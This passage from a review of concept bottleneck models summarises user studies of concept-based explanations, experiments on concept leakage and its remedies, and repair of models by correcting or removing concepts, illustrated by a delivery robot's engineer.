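Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested two models that, unlike the price model, had to predict concepts. In one study, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and in another, 342 people sorted photographs of two similar sparrow species. Each model used six yes/no concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request" for the emails or "striped chest" and "white throat" for the birds.

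The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of support: none, the model's answer alone, the answer with the six concepts, or the answer with concepts that people could switch on and off to see whether the answer changed. Everyone judged ten items. The model was right on eight and wrong on two, and nobody learned during the task whether their own answers were right.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, when the model was right |
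|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

In both tasks, people given concepts did significantly better than people with no support. They scored two to four points higher than people who saw only the model's answer, but this difference was not significant in either task. Most of the improvement over working alone could have come from the model's answer.

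For debugging, the items that the model got wrong matter most. On such emails, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, and people who saw only the answer were right 55% of the time. Perhaps seeing "time pressure: detected" beside an email without any deadline makes a reader doubt the verdict as well. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that named concepts help people notice a wrong decision, but it isn't strong, because each person saw only two such emails and the difference is barely significant (p = 0.047, where the threshold is 0.05). The sparrow study found no significant difference on the items that the model got wrong.

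People who could edit the concepts were more likely to change those the model had got wrong than those it had got right. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. With emails, where it is a matter of opinion whether a message has an "operational tone", they changed 22% and 9%. Two-thirds of the wrong sparrow concepts stayed unchanged even though the task was easier than real use would be, because Bogani and colleagues picked photographs in which all six features were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. About a third of the people who could edit (31 of 87 with emails, 30 of 86 with sparrows) never changed any concepts.

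People who could edit the variables were right on 88% of the sparrows for which they made an edit and 79% of the others. Their overall accuracy was 83%. Excluding the 30 people who never edited raises it to 86%, which is significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the answer.

This comparison is flawed because people chose whether to edit. The published figures imply that the 30 non-editors scored between 75% and 80%. They may have done worse because they didn't edit, or because they weren't trying very hard. The answer-only group surely had such people too, but nobody can identify and exclude them, since that group had nothing to edit. The editors, who were the more motivated part of their group, are therefore being compared with the entire answer-only group.

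Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that if keenness were the whole explanation, leaving out the non-editors should have raised accuracy on emails as well, and it didn't. This helps their case only a little, because looking harder at a bird with a clearly striped chest may well improve accuracy more than looking harder at the tone of an email. Self-selection can't distort the comparison between people who could edit and people who could only look, because they were assigned to those groups at random. Those groups scored 83% and 82% on sparrows, and 83% each on emails.

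Editing also seems to have lowered people's opinion of the model. Those who edited agreed less than the answer-only group with the statement that the system could outperform a novice. Bogani and colleagues treat this as a possible loss of trust, but the model was wrong on one item in five, so a somewhat lower opinion may have been correct.

### Skin photographs and Blackjack

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by having a program fill in the true concept values, and the model's answers improved. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) instead let people change the values, using a slider for each concept. The model updated its answer when somebody moved a slider.

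Twelve dermatology experts each diagnosed ten photographs as either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model based its diagnosis on 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70% of the photographs. Seven of the experts made a total of 93 edits, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. Experts who edited were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

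The experts chose the model's diagnosis in 81.8% of the cases they didn't edit, which is more often than the model was right, and agreed with its original diagnosis in 65.6% of the cases they edited. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing made the experts' trust match the model's accuracy, and that experts who didn't edit trusted it too much. But doubt about the diagnosis could easily have led to the editing instead, because a dermatologist who thinks a diagnosis is wrong has a reason to use the sliders and one who agrees with it does not. All twelve experts had sliders, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

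In the other experiment, the 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, formed eight groups of 13 and played Blackjack with suggestions from a model. The concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand or the dealer's first card. The researchers used two models, one that identified the best move 98.9% of the time and one that did so 81.3% of the time. The second was less accurate because they had trained it on aces and sevens with a different design.

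Players agreed with the model more often when they saw the concepts. Agreement rose from 79.8% to 84.5% with the good model and from 70.4% to 73.9% with the weaker one. The share of correct moves also rose, from 84.6% to 91.0% with the good model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the weaker one. Both effects are significant in a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility that concepts do harm (p = 0.036 for agreement and 0.042 for accuracy), but not in the usual two-tailed test, which doubles these p-values.

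Editing also raised agreement. Players chose a move the model had suggested in 86.7% of cases with edits and 77.1% of cases without. But players who edited were not significantly more accurate than the others, and Furby and colleagues warn that editing can lead to over-trust. Players may feel they have checked the model after moving the sliders, even though they have only seen how its suggestion changes with different numbers.

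The edits were often correct. In the skin study and with the weaker Blackjack model, they left the concept values about as accurate as before or more so. However, the model's answers mostly did not improve. Furby and colleagues suspect that people correct the concepts they would use themselves, while the model may give more weight to others. If so, the engineer could correct an obviously wrong `floor_wet` without changing what the robot does.

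These experiments are too small to support many firm conclusions. Bogani and colleagues add that the skin study had no group that worked unaided, saw only the diagnosis, or saw concepts without sliders. It therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of concepts and editing. In the Blackjack study, people played without the model only in their first game. They also had to use continuous sliders for yes/no facts, such as whether the dealer's cards were worth ten, where the meaning of a setting like 0.6 is unclear.

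### How many concepts a person can use

Bogani and colleagues stopped at six concepts partly because Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) had asked, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, how many are too many. Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112 concepts, and some methods for explaining image networks use more than a thousand.

The researchers recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", and marked the ones in the picture. A program added up the weights of the marked concepts to score each of four kinds of scene. The researchers then checked whether the highest-scoring kind was the one the model had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example pictures that the model had put in the same class, instead of concepts, and guessed the model's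 answer from those.

| What people saw | Concepts found, of those present | Time per picture | Model's answer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Marking concepts is close to what the engineer does when she compares a logged value with the video. Even with only eight concepts on the list, people missed more than a quarter of those present. These oversights sometimes kept them from identifying the model's answer. Perfect marking would have identified it every time, because the researchers used only pictures whose true concepts lead to that answer.

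Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32 concepts, which later studies often cite. They based it largely on a question about which explanation people would prefer, given that longer ones matched the model more often. Of the participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, nearly three quarters chose 16 or fewer, and only 6% chose 64. The limit doesn't mark a point where understanding breaks down. In a separate task, the share of answers people identified hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody had to mark more than 32. The participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers say that a developer debugging a model might accept a longer list.

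How many named variables people can handle also depends on what they have to do with them. In the apartment experiment, eight weights were too many for people to multiply and add in their heads. Going through a list and marking which items are present is easier, but it gets slower and less reliable as the list grows. An engineer who only wants the largest contributions to one decision can have a program sort them, as in the method of De Santis and colleagues, so a model can have far more named variables than the engineer has to read at once.

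The example pictures in the last row of the table are the closest these experiments come to testing a model without names, because a developer can collect such examples for any classifier, including one that works entirely with a dense embedding. Participants identified the model's answer almost as well with examples as with concepts, and took less time. The gap of about four points is small compared with the standard deviations of participants' scores, which were 22 to 30 points. Names therefore had little or no advantage over examples for predicting a model's answer about a picture. Examples may not work as well for explaining a mistake, because a set of similar pictures doesn't show which of their common features the model used.

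### Looking for a fault in the model

Researchers can test whether people can debug a model by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues did this with eleven data scientists at a large technology company. Each participant received census data from 1994, a model that used the data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a tool for inspecting the model.

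Six of them used a generalized additive model, which people can read directly because it draws one curve for each named input and adds up the results. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs of a model too complex to read. The researchers had tampered with the data before training. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, as careless analysts sometimes do with missing values. The chart for age therefore had a spike at 38.

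The test was lenient, because a question directed the data scientists to each problem and any sign of confusion or suspicion in the reply counted as finding it. They found 2.5 of the six problems on average. That average overstates how well they examined the data, because the two problems that most of them caught were general cautions. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, and eight saw that twenty misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve it. The other four problems were in the data itself, and the data scientists found these 11 times out of a possible 44. Four people noticed the false ages, three noticed that education appeared twice in different forms, three noticed the arbitrary grouping of working hours, and one noticed that a single type of employer had three different names.

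The participants could read all the variable names and see the spike. One of them remarked on the strong effect of being 38 and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the eleven participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This resembles McDermott's renaming test, but the new names were misleading instead of meaningless. People who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to write down a suspicion about it, and they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Overall, roughly two thirds of people thought the model was ready. One person who saw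 a rearranged chart said it made sense that education, full-time work and marriage all pointed to a high income.

Familiar names make stories like this easy to tell. Wrong names also occur without anyone planting them. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two collections of labelled pictures to name 123 neurons in the same network, and 60 of them got very different names. Neuron 239 was named "pool table" using one collection and "horse" using the other. Someone who sees only one name has no obvious reason to question it.

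Some of the survey's results do favour readable models. People who used the additive model understood its charts better than people who used SHAP, and were more sceptical when the names were wrong. The tools explained two different models, so the tool may not be the only reason. Experience also helped, as people who had worked with machine learning for longer were less willing to approve the model.

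In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people object when a model uses something irrelevant. Their 59 participants rated a simulated AI that judged from a picture whether a person near a railway line was in danger. To explain each judgement, the screen showed five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. The AI had used any feature that all five shared with the original picture and ignored any feature that varied among them.

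An instruction video warned that pictures could be too similar, which would raise doubts about whether the AI could cope with new scenes. On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave the AI 60.1 when the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same across its pictures and 48.5 when it varied. The background was irrelevant to the danger, and they gave the AI 55.0 when it stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that could be due to chance. Only five of the 59 people clearly preferred varied backgrounds. When the five pictures varied in distance, people even preferred the background to stay the same, so they rewarded consistency in the irrelevant feature even when the relevant one was inconsistent.

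Müller and Klausing suggest that people answered an easier question than the one they had been asked. They considered whether a feature matters for danger, and disregarded it if it didn't, when they needed to consider whether the AI was using it. The robot's engineer could make the same mistake with brightness, since brightness has nothing to do with whether a person is near. But this study is only indirect evidence about named variables, because the AI was imaginary, the participants were novices, and the explanations were pictures without captions. A written line such as "background: used" might have been harder to ignore.

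Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in image classifiers by training them on pictures in which a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background went with one class. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to pictures that the model had put in other classes. The model qualified if this switched its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time.

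They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned one group, chosen at random, that the model might rely on spurious cues, and gave the other group no warning. They compared three aids with a control that showed only predictions: heat maps of the important parts of a picture, scores for how strongly the model's answer depends on a named concept, and lists of the most influential training pictures.

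None of the aids helped people who didn't know what to look for. Among people who did know, only the concept scores helped, and only with cues that were visible in the picture. This advantage comes after the hardest part of the search, because someone has to think of a concept before the method can score it. If a network detects arthritis from the hospital's tag on the x-ray, "hospital tag" gets a score only after someone suspects the tags.

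*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes another way to measure what explanations reveal, and argues that some may expose a cue nobody has thought of. It doesn't test people, so it doesn't show whether anyone would notice the cue. In the census study, seven of the eleven data scientists didn't question a spike at age 38 that was in front of them, and the robot's log has no entry for brightness at all.

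## Measurements of whether a concept carries only what its name says

People rarely question a plausible name, so measuring a variable is a better way to find out whether its name is accurate. Researchers compare how much information a classifier can extract from a model's predicted concepts with how much it can extract from the true concepts. They also check which part of the input each prediction depends on.

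### Odd or even from two concepts

Suppose a model has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and its only concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4". If all ten digits are equally common, correct yes/no values for these concepts let the model classify every 3 and 4 correctly, which is 20% of the pictures. The other eight digits get "no" for both concepts, and half of them are odd, so the model can only guess. Its best possible accuracy is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

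Most concept bottleneck models pass on scores between 0 and 1, called *soft* values, rather than yes/no (*hard*) values. An 8 looks a little like a 3, so a network might give an image of an 8 a score of 0.07 for "is a 3" and an image of a 1 only 0.02. Anyone reading the log would take both scores as "no". But a second network, trained on thousands of such scores, can learn that 0.07 usually goes with an 8, and therefore with an even number.

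Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran this test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy averaged 59.6%, almost exactly the ceiling, when they rounded the scores to yes or no, and 64.2% when they left them unrounded. They also removed every 3 and 4, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every picture. Accuracy was then 50.5% with rounded scores, about what guessing would give, and 67.3% with unrounded scores.

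In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" on pictures of digits that included neither. Their model predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy. They had trained the concept network first, without odd/even labels, so its training did not reward it for encoding whether a digit was odd or even.

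Their explanation is that a score depends on how far a picture lies from the concept's boundary, even when every picture lies on the same side. The score therefore partly reflects where the picture sits among all the others. The "is a 4" scores had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the pictures vary most, and that position alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

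Predicted concept scores can carry extra information even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of possible pictures with random planes and labelled each picture by which side of each plane it fell on. They used pictures of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and tested how well the labels for 100 planes predicted whether a digit was odd or even. The true yes/no labels gave 78.3% accuracy, while the predicted scores gave 92.4%. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the named concepts matter. A predicted score for "increased tremors" could predict Parkinson's disease well mainly because it carries information about something other than tremors.

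### Which pixels a concept depends on

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) examined bird models with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that the bird's eye was often important for predicting its other attributes. Occasionally a map matched its concept's name, as with a dagger-shaped bill, but the same pixels also supported other concepts in the same picture.

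Saliency maps are weak evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that the existing methods don't suit these models. Still, there is good reason to expect such results, because birds of a species share their labels, so a network that recognizes the species from any feature can get "leg color" right. The chest x-ray results in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) give some support to this explanation. The model used much the same pixels for every concept when it was trained with one set of labels per class. When it was trained with labels for individual images, it used distinctly different pixels for different concepts, although some of those pixels lay outside the region marked for the concept.

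### Measuring leakage

The mutual information $I(A; B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's representation of it, and $Y$ the right answer. Espinosa Zarlenga sets out two forms of leakage. In *task leakage*, the predicted concept contains more information about the answer than the true concept does:

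$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

In *inter-concept leakage*, it contains more information about some other concept $C_j$:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

The odd/even experiment demonstrates task leakage. To test for leakage between concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent random numbers and used whether each was positive as a concept. The model had to decide whether at least two of the three were positive. Because the numbers were independent, no concept should contain information about the other two. But each predicted concept identified each of the others with a score of about 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers left out the third concept, the remaining two each identified it with a score of about 0.75. The true values of two concepts allow at most 75% accuracy on this task, but the model exceeded 90% with two predicted values.

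Leakage between concepts makes a list of contributions misleading. If the robot's score for "floor wet" also carries information about people, the engineer may see a large contribution from "floor wet" that a person actually caused. In an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, one concept appeared more important to the decision than it was.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure task leakage for a whole set of concepts at once:

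$$I(Y; \hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}, C)$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. When the concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4" and the pictures show all ten digits, $H(Y \mid C)$ is 0.8 bits, because the concepts leave two equally likely answers for eight pictures in ten. So at most 0.8 bits can leak. To estimate the two terms, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare how well each predicts the answer.

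A simpler measure is the accuracy surplus, which is accuracy with soft scores minus accuracy with yes/no values. In Lockhart and colleagues' test, it was 4.6 points with all ten digits and 16.8 points without the 3s and 4s. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using the surplus for debugging, because a large surplus may mean that the concepts are irrelevant to the task or need refining.

But a surplus of zero doesn't rule out leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models to grade knee x-rays from one concept at a time. When they trained the concept and the grade jointly, the typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for a model given the concept's true value, so every concept showed a clear surplus. With all ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.42 and the error from true values was 0.16. Mistakes in the predicted concepts now raise the error far more than any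 leaked information could lower it, so we can't tell from this comparison whether leakage remains.

Neither measure would catch the delivery robot's fault. In the night footage, the predicted and true distances nearly always agree, so the prediction adds no information and the leakage is close to zero. On a sunny afternoon, the predicted distance is wrong, but the brightness it follows doesn't help predict whether the robot should stop. Both measures detect extra information about the answer, so they can't detect a variable that depends on the wrong thing but happens to match its label.

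### Why training produces leakage

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain the effect of joint training with cats and dogs. Both have fur and a tail, so true values for "fur" and "tail" can't distinguish them. But a network can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for every cat and slightly below it for every dog. This hardly raises the penalty for wrong concepts, and it greatly lowers the penalty for wrong answers. (Anyone who then corrects "fur" to exactly 1 erases the code, which can make the answer worse.)

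The weight $\lambda$ on the concept penalty determines how much of this leakage lowers the total training loss. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models to identify handwritten digits from 18 concepts about their shape, such as "length: large" or "thickness: small". These concepts are far from enough to identify a digit. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and all the models use the same kind of final classifier.

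| Training | Concepts | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no values | 89.9 | 46.3 |
| Soft values, concepts trained first | 89.9 | 52.3 |
| Soft values, joint, λ = 100 | 90.6 | 56.1 |
| Soft values, joint, λ = 1 | 87.9 | 95.0 |
| Soft values, joint, λ = 0.1 | 83.4 | 98.2 |

With $\lambda$ at 1, the concepts were only two points less accurate than in the yes/no model, but accuracy on digits had more than doubled. An engineer who checked the concepts against held-out labels would see slightly lower accuracy and no sign that the concepts now encoded the digit.

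Such a code helps a model more when its set of concepts is incomplete. Ragkousis and Parbhoo found that leakage in a bird model fell as they added groups of attributes. The way most models predict concepts also contributes to leakage. According to Havasi and colleagues, a network that predicts each concept separately can't represent that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. If it is unsure, it may give both a middling score. The final layer can learn what that combination means only if it receives soft values rather than yes/no values.

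### Remedies and their costs

Rounding concept values to yes or no removes the difference between 0.02 and 0.07, but also removes real uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which one class contained all the points whose concept was impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept was the best clue to the class. Soft values gave 99.7% accuracy, and yes/no values gave 51.9%.

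They recovered most of this by running the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the votes. Accuracy on the artificial data rose to 95.2%, while on the digits it stayed at 59.8%, in line with the ceiling. The rounding has to come before the averaging. When they averaged unrounded scores on the digits without 3s and 4s, accuracy was 64.9%, so the leakage remained.

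*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that yes/no values can leak too, through irrelevant concepts. The random planes show how this might happen, since even their true yes/no values gave 78.3% accuracy. This isn't leakage by the definitions above, because the true values already contain the information. But someone who interprets a decision using a hundred irrelevant concepts would still be misled.

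Another remedy is to train the two halves of the model separately, with the final layer learning from the true yes/no concept labels instead of the predicted scores. Training the concepts first isn't enough, as the 69% result shows, because a final layer trained on the scores can still learn what the small differences in them mean. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that separate training may be the only kind that gives concept bottleneck models their intended benefits.

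Havasi and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on bird photographs and tried to reduce it with a richer concept model. Their network predicts the concepts one at a time, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones, and passes on only yes/no values. In the table, a photograph counts in the middle column only if the model gets all 112 attributes right.

| Model | All attributes right | Species right |
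|---|---|---|
| Soft, final layer trained on true labels | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, concepts trained first | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes/no, concepts predicted separately | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes/no, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with the smallest weight in the table identified 82.1% of the birds but almost never got every attribute of a bird right. One wrong attribute out of 112 counts as a failure, so it may still have predicted most attributes correctly. The model that predicted concepts in sequence came within a point of the best joint model on species and did far better on attributes. The comparison somewhat favors the yes/no models, because they had a larger final network and trained for at least two and a half times as many rounds. According to the published timings, the sequential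 model took about 4.6 hours to train, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model.

The sequential model's two scores are also suspiciously close. A network could recognize the species first and then fill in that species' shared list of attributes, in which case it would get all the attributes right in almost exactly the cases where it got the species right. Havasi and colleagues don't test for this. If the model does work this way, the leakage is zero, but the attributes don't explain how it identified the bird.

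For incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes/no variables, up to 100 for the birds. They also estimate how complete the named concepts are:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{I(Y; C)}{I(Y; C, X)}$$

where $X$ is the input and a complete set scores 1. With the side channel, the yes/no model matched the accuracy of a joint soft model even when it had few named concepts, which suggests that the unnamed variables held what the soft model was leaking.

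Ragkousis and Parbhoo accept some leakage but confine it to places where an engineer can see it. They first fit a decision tree to the true yes/no concepts. When the tree can't split a group of cases any further, they try to split it again using soft scores for the concepts that led to that group, with the same minimum group size. Any new split must then come from leaked information, and the resulting reduction in uncertainty about the answer measures the leakage in bits.

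In a bird model with 45 attributes, the tree couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. Soft scores separated them because the red-bellied birds scored below 70% for "solid breast pattern". On a small digit task, soft scores extended three of the tree's fifteen paths. The largest gain was on one path, where accuracy rose from 44.9% to 57.7% with 0.23 bits of leakage. With jointly trained concepts, accuracy on the same path reached 80.7%, with 0.97 bits of leakage.

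This helps the engineer locate a cause, because they know which decisions follow from the plain meaning of the names and which depend on a threshold like 70%. But it lowers accuracy. The bird model scored 47.4%, compared with 55.6% for a tree that could use soft scores everywhere. Ragkousis and Parbhoo also say that the combined trees are hard to inspect for very large datasets.

### Which designs leak most

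The experiments on digits and birds suggest that joint training with a small concept penalty is the worst case among models with one number per concept. Models with a vector per concept can carry more extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that concept embedding models may be less interpretable than ordinary concept bottleneck models, because their richer vectors tend to amplify leakage. This fits the earlier finding that the vectors for "has white wings" also group birds by species.

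Makonnen and colleagues tested their leakage score mainly on artificial data, so they could control the amount of leakage. They constructed the "predicted" concepts themselves and mixed in extra information at 30 known levels. In nearly all settings, the score fell as the leakage fell, and it was generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. But how steadily it fell depended on the classifiers used to estimate it, and a few estimates were negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information. Early tests on jointly trained models gave the results they expected.

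These tests show that the score tracks leakage the researchers put in, but not that a model with a higher score makes more mistakes or gives worse explanations. In fact, the digit models above with the most leakage made by far the fewest mistakes.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because an incomplete set of concepts limits a model's accuracy. Using language models to list the concepts doesn't solve this, since models built on those lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Studies suggest that users don't want to give up accuracy for interpretability. A practical model therefore has to get the information its concepts lack from elsewhere, which is task leakage by definition.

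What matters, on this view, is where the extra information sits. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if each concept's representation splits into a part that carries the concept and a remainder $R$, and two conditions hold. The remainders together must supply what the concepts leave out:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

And what each concept contributes to the answer must sit in the part that a person overwrites when correcting it. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong answers when a program has set all the concepts to their true values:

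$$L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c^*)),\, y^*\big)$$

Minimizing this penalty provably achieves the first condition, provided that corrections already affect only the right part and the final layer is flexible enough. It is only hypothesized to achieve the second, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions and using the corrected value is simpler than encoding the same fact again elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga found indirect support for this by training an ordinary network with the penalty but no concept labelling loss. The neurons that the program had overwritten came to predict their concepts fairly well, scoring 81 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

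The main test compares the bird model with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers to the model without leakage. The first was about 26 points more accurate, while its concepts scored 93.7 on the same scale, against 93.9 for the other model's. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average, about as many as two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting point (4.45). Without the new penalty, the overlap was 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why, if one of these models counts as interpretable, the other should not. Critics who say that leakage makes a model uninterpretable should specify what they would measure.

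Measurements could cover debugging tasks, such as noticing a wrong decision. The leaky model seems no worse for this task. Its concepts are almost as accurate, so comparing them with the photograph should work about as well, and it makes far fewer wrong decisions.

Locating the cause is harder. The gap in accuracy means that the two models must disagree on at least a quarter of the photographs, so the unnamed numbers matter more often than the overlap in weights suggests. Hundreds of small contributions can add up to a large one, and a list of the top five weights doesn't show this. An engineer could at least add up the contributions of the 500 unnamed numbers to see whether they decided the case. She couldn't do this with a soft score or a concept embedding, because the extra information is inside the named variable.

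Someone debugging a model needs to explain the answer it gave, even when that answer is wrong. If the model has no leakage, its concepts account for that answer completely, even if the concept set is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that such a model, like one with leakage, can't fully explain its predictions, but this confuses the model's answer with the right answer, which an incomplete concept set can't account for.

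The defence is weakest on predicting where a fault will recur. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts and changed conditions are legitimate concerns but sets them aside because they affect all neural networks. Yet storing anything that helps predict the answer in the training data, including shortcuts, helps the remainder meet the first condition for benign leakage. Suppose the delivery robot has no concept for objects on the floor, and most of the boxes in its training footage stood beside a red fire door. The unnamed remainder could then carry "red door" instead of "box". When the robot stops at a red door with nothing in its way, all its named variables are correct, and the engineer can work out that the remainder caused the stop, but not that the robot will stop at every other red door in the building.

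## Repair experiments: correcting, removing and retraining concepts

The robot's engineer can repair one wrong stop by overwriting a number, but she has to change the model to keep the robot from stopping at every red door. Researchers have tried both kinds of repair, mostly on bird images and x-rays, and usually with a program in place of the engineer.

### Correcting one decision at a time

Later repair experiments followed the pattern of one that Koh and colleagues ran in 2020 on their knee x-ray model. The first half of the model predicts ten clinical variables, and the second half uses them to compute an arthritis grade. A program replaces one predicted value with the true value from the dataset, and the second half recomputes the grade. The program then corrects a second variable as well, and so on, in a fixed order that the researchers chose using separate x-rays. Correcting two of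 the ten variables reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale of grades from 0 to 3.

Correcting the bird models took more work. The program corrected attributes in groups, so one query about wing colour settled every yes/no attribute for wing colour. It picked the groups at random, many of them probably irrelevant to the bird in question, and accuracy didn't rise much until after several corrections. Some versions of the model also pass on unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so there is no obvious number for "yes". The researchers used a score near the top of the range found in training for "yes" and one near the bottom for "no". When they rebuilt the joint model to pass on probabilities, corrections worked better, but its error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

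No person made corrections in these tests. Lee and colleagues say the knee results improved after domain experts made edits, but the true values came from the dataset, and most of them record a single radiologist's reading. Koh and colleagues say only that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, and that showing this would take careful studies with people. The bird results are also optimistic, because the program never gets an attribute wrong. In Furby and colleagues' experiments, where real people moved the sliders, the model's answers mostly did not improve.

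How well corrections work depends on how the model was trained. After all ten corrections, the knee model whose halves were trained separately had the smallest error, although its error was slightly larger than the others' before any corrections. Its second half had learned from true concept values, so the corrected values were like its training inputs. In a joint model with a very small concept penalty (λ = 0.01), replacing the predicted concepts with true values slightly increased the error. The predictions had moved away from the concept labels during training, and the second half had learned to use them that way.

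### Removing a concept and retraining

Correcting one x-ray doesn't correct the next x-ray with the same fault. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tried to repair the model permanently. People first delete the concepts that the decision shouldn't depend on, and then a program retrains the model.

Their main test, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training pictures of water birds and land birds. Only 56 of the 1,113 water birds appear on land, so a model can do well by relying on the background, but it then fails on the rare combinations. The researchers therefore report accuracy on the worst-scoring of the four combinations of bird and background. They did the same for pictures of cats and dogs, where the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

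Six computer science graduate students inspected two kinds of model. The first uses concepts with written names, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak". The second uses unnamed concepts, and for each one the students saw the ten patches of training pictures that activate it most. They marked every concept that looked irrelevant to the task, and the program set its weight to zero. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

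| Model and pictures | Original | Deletion only | Deletion, ordinary retraining | Deletion, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts, birds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Named concepts, cats and dogs | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |
| Image patches, birds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| Image patches, cats and dogs | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |

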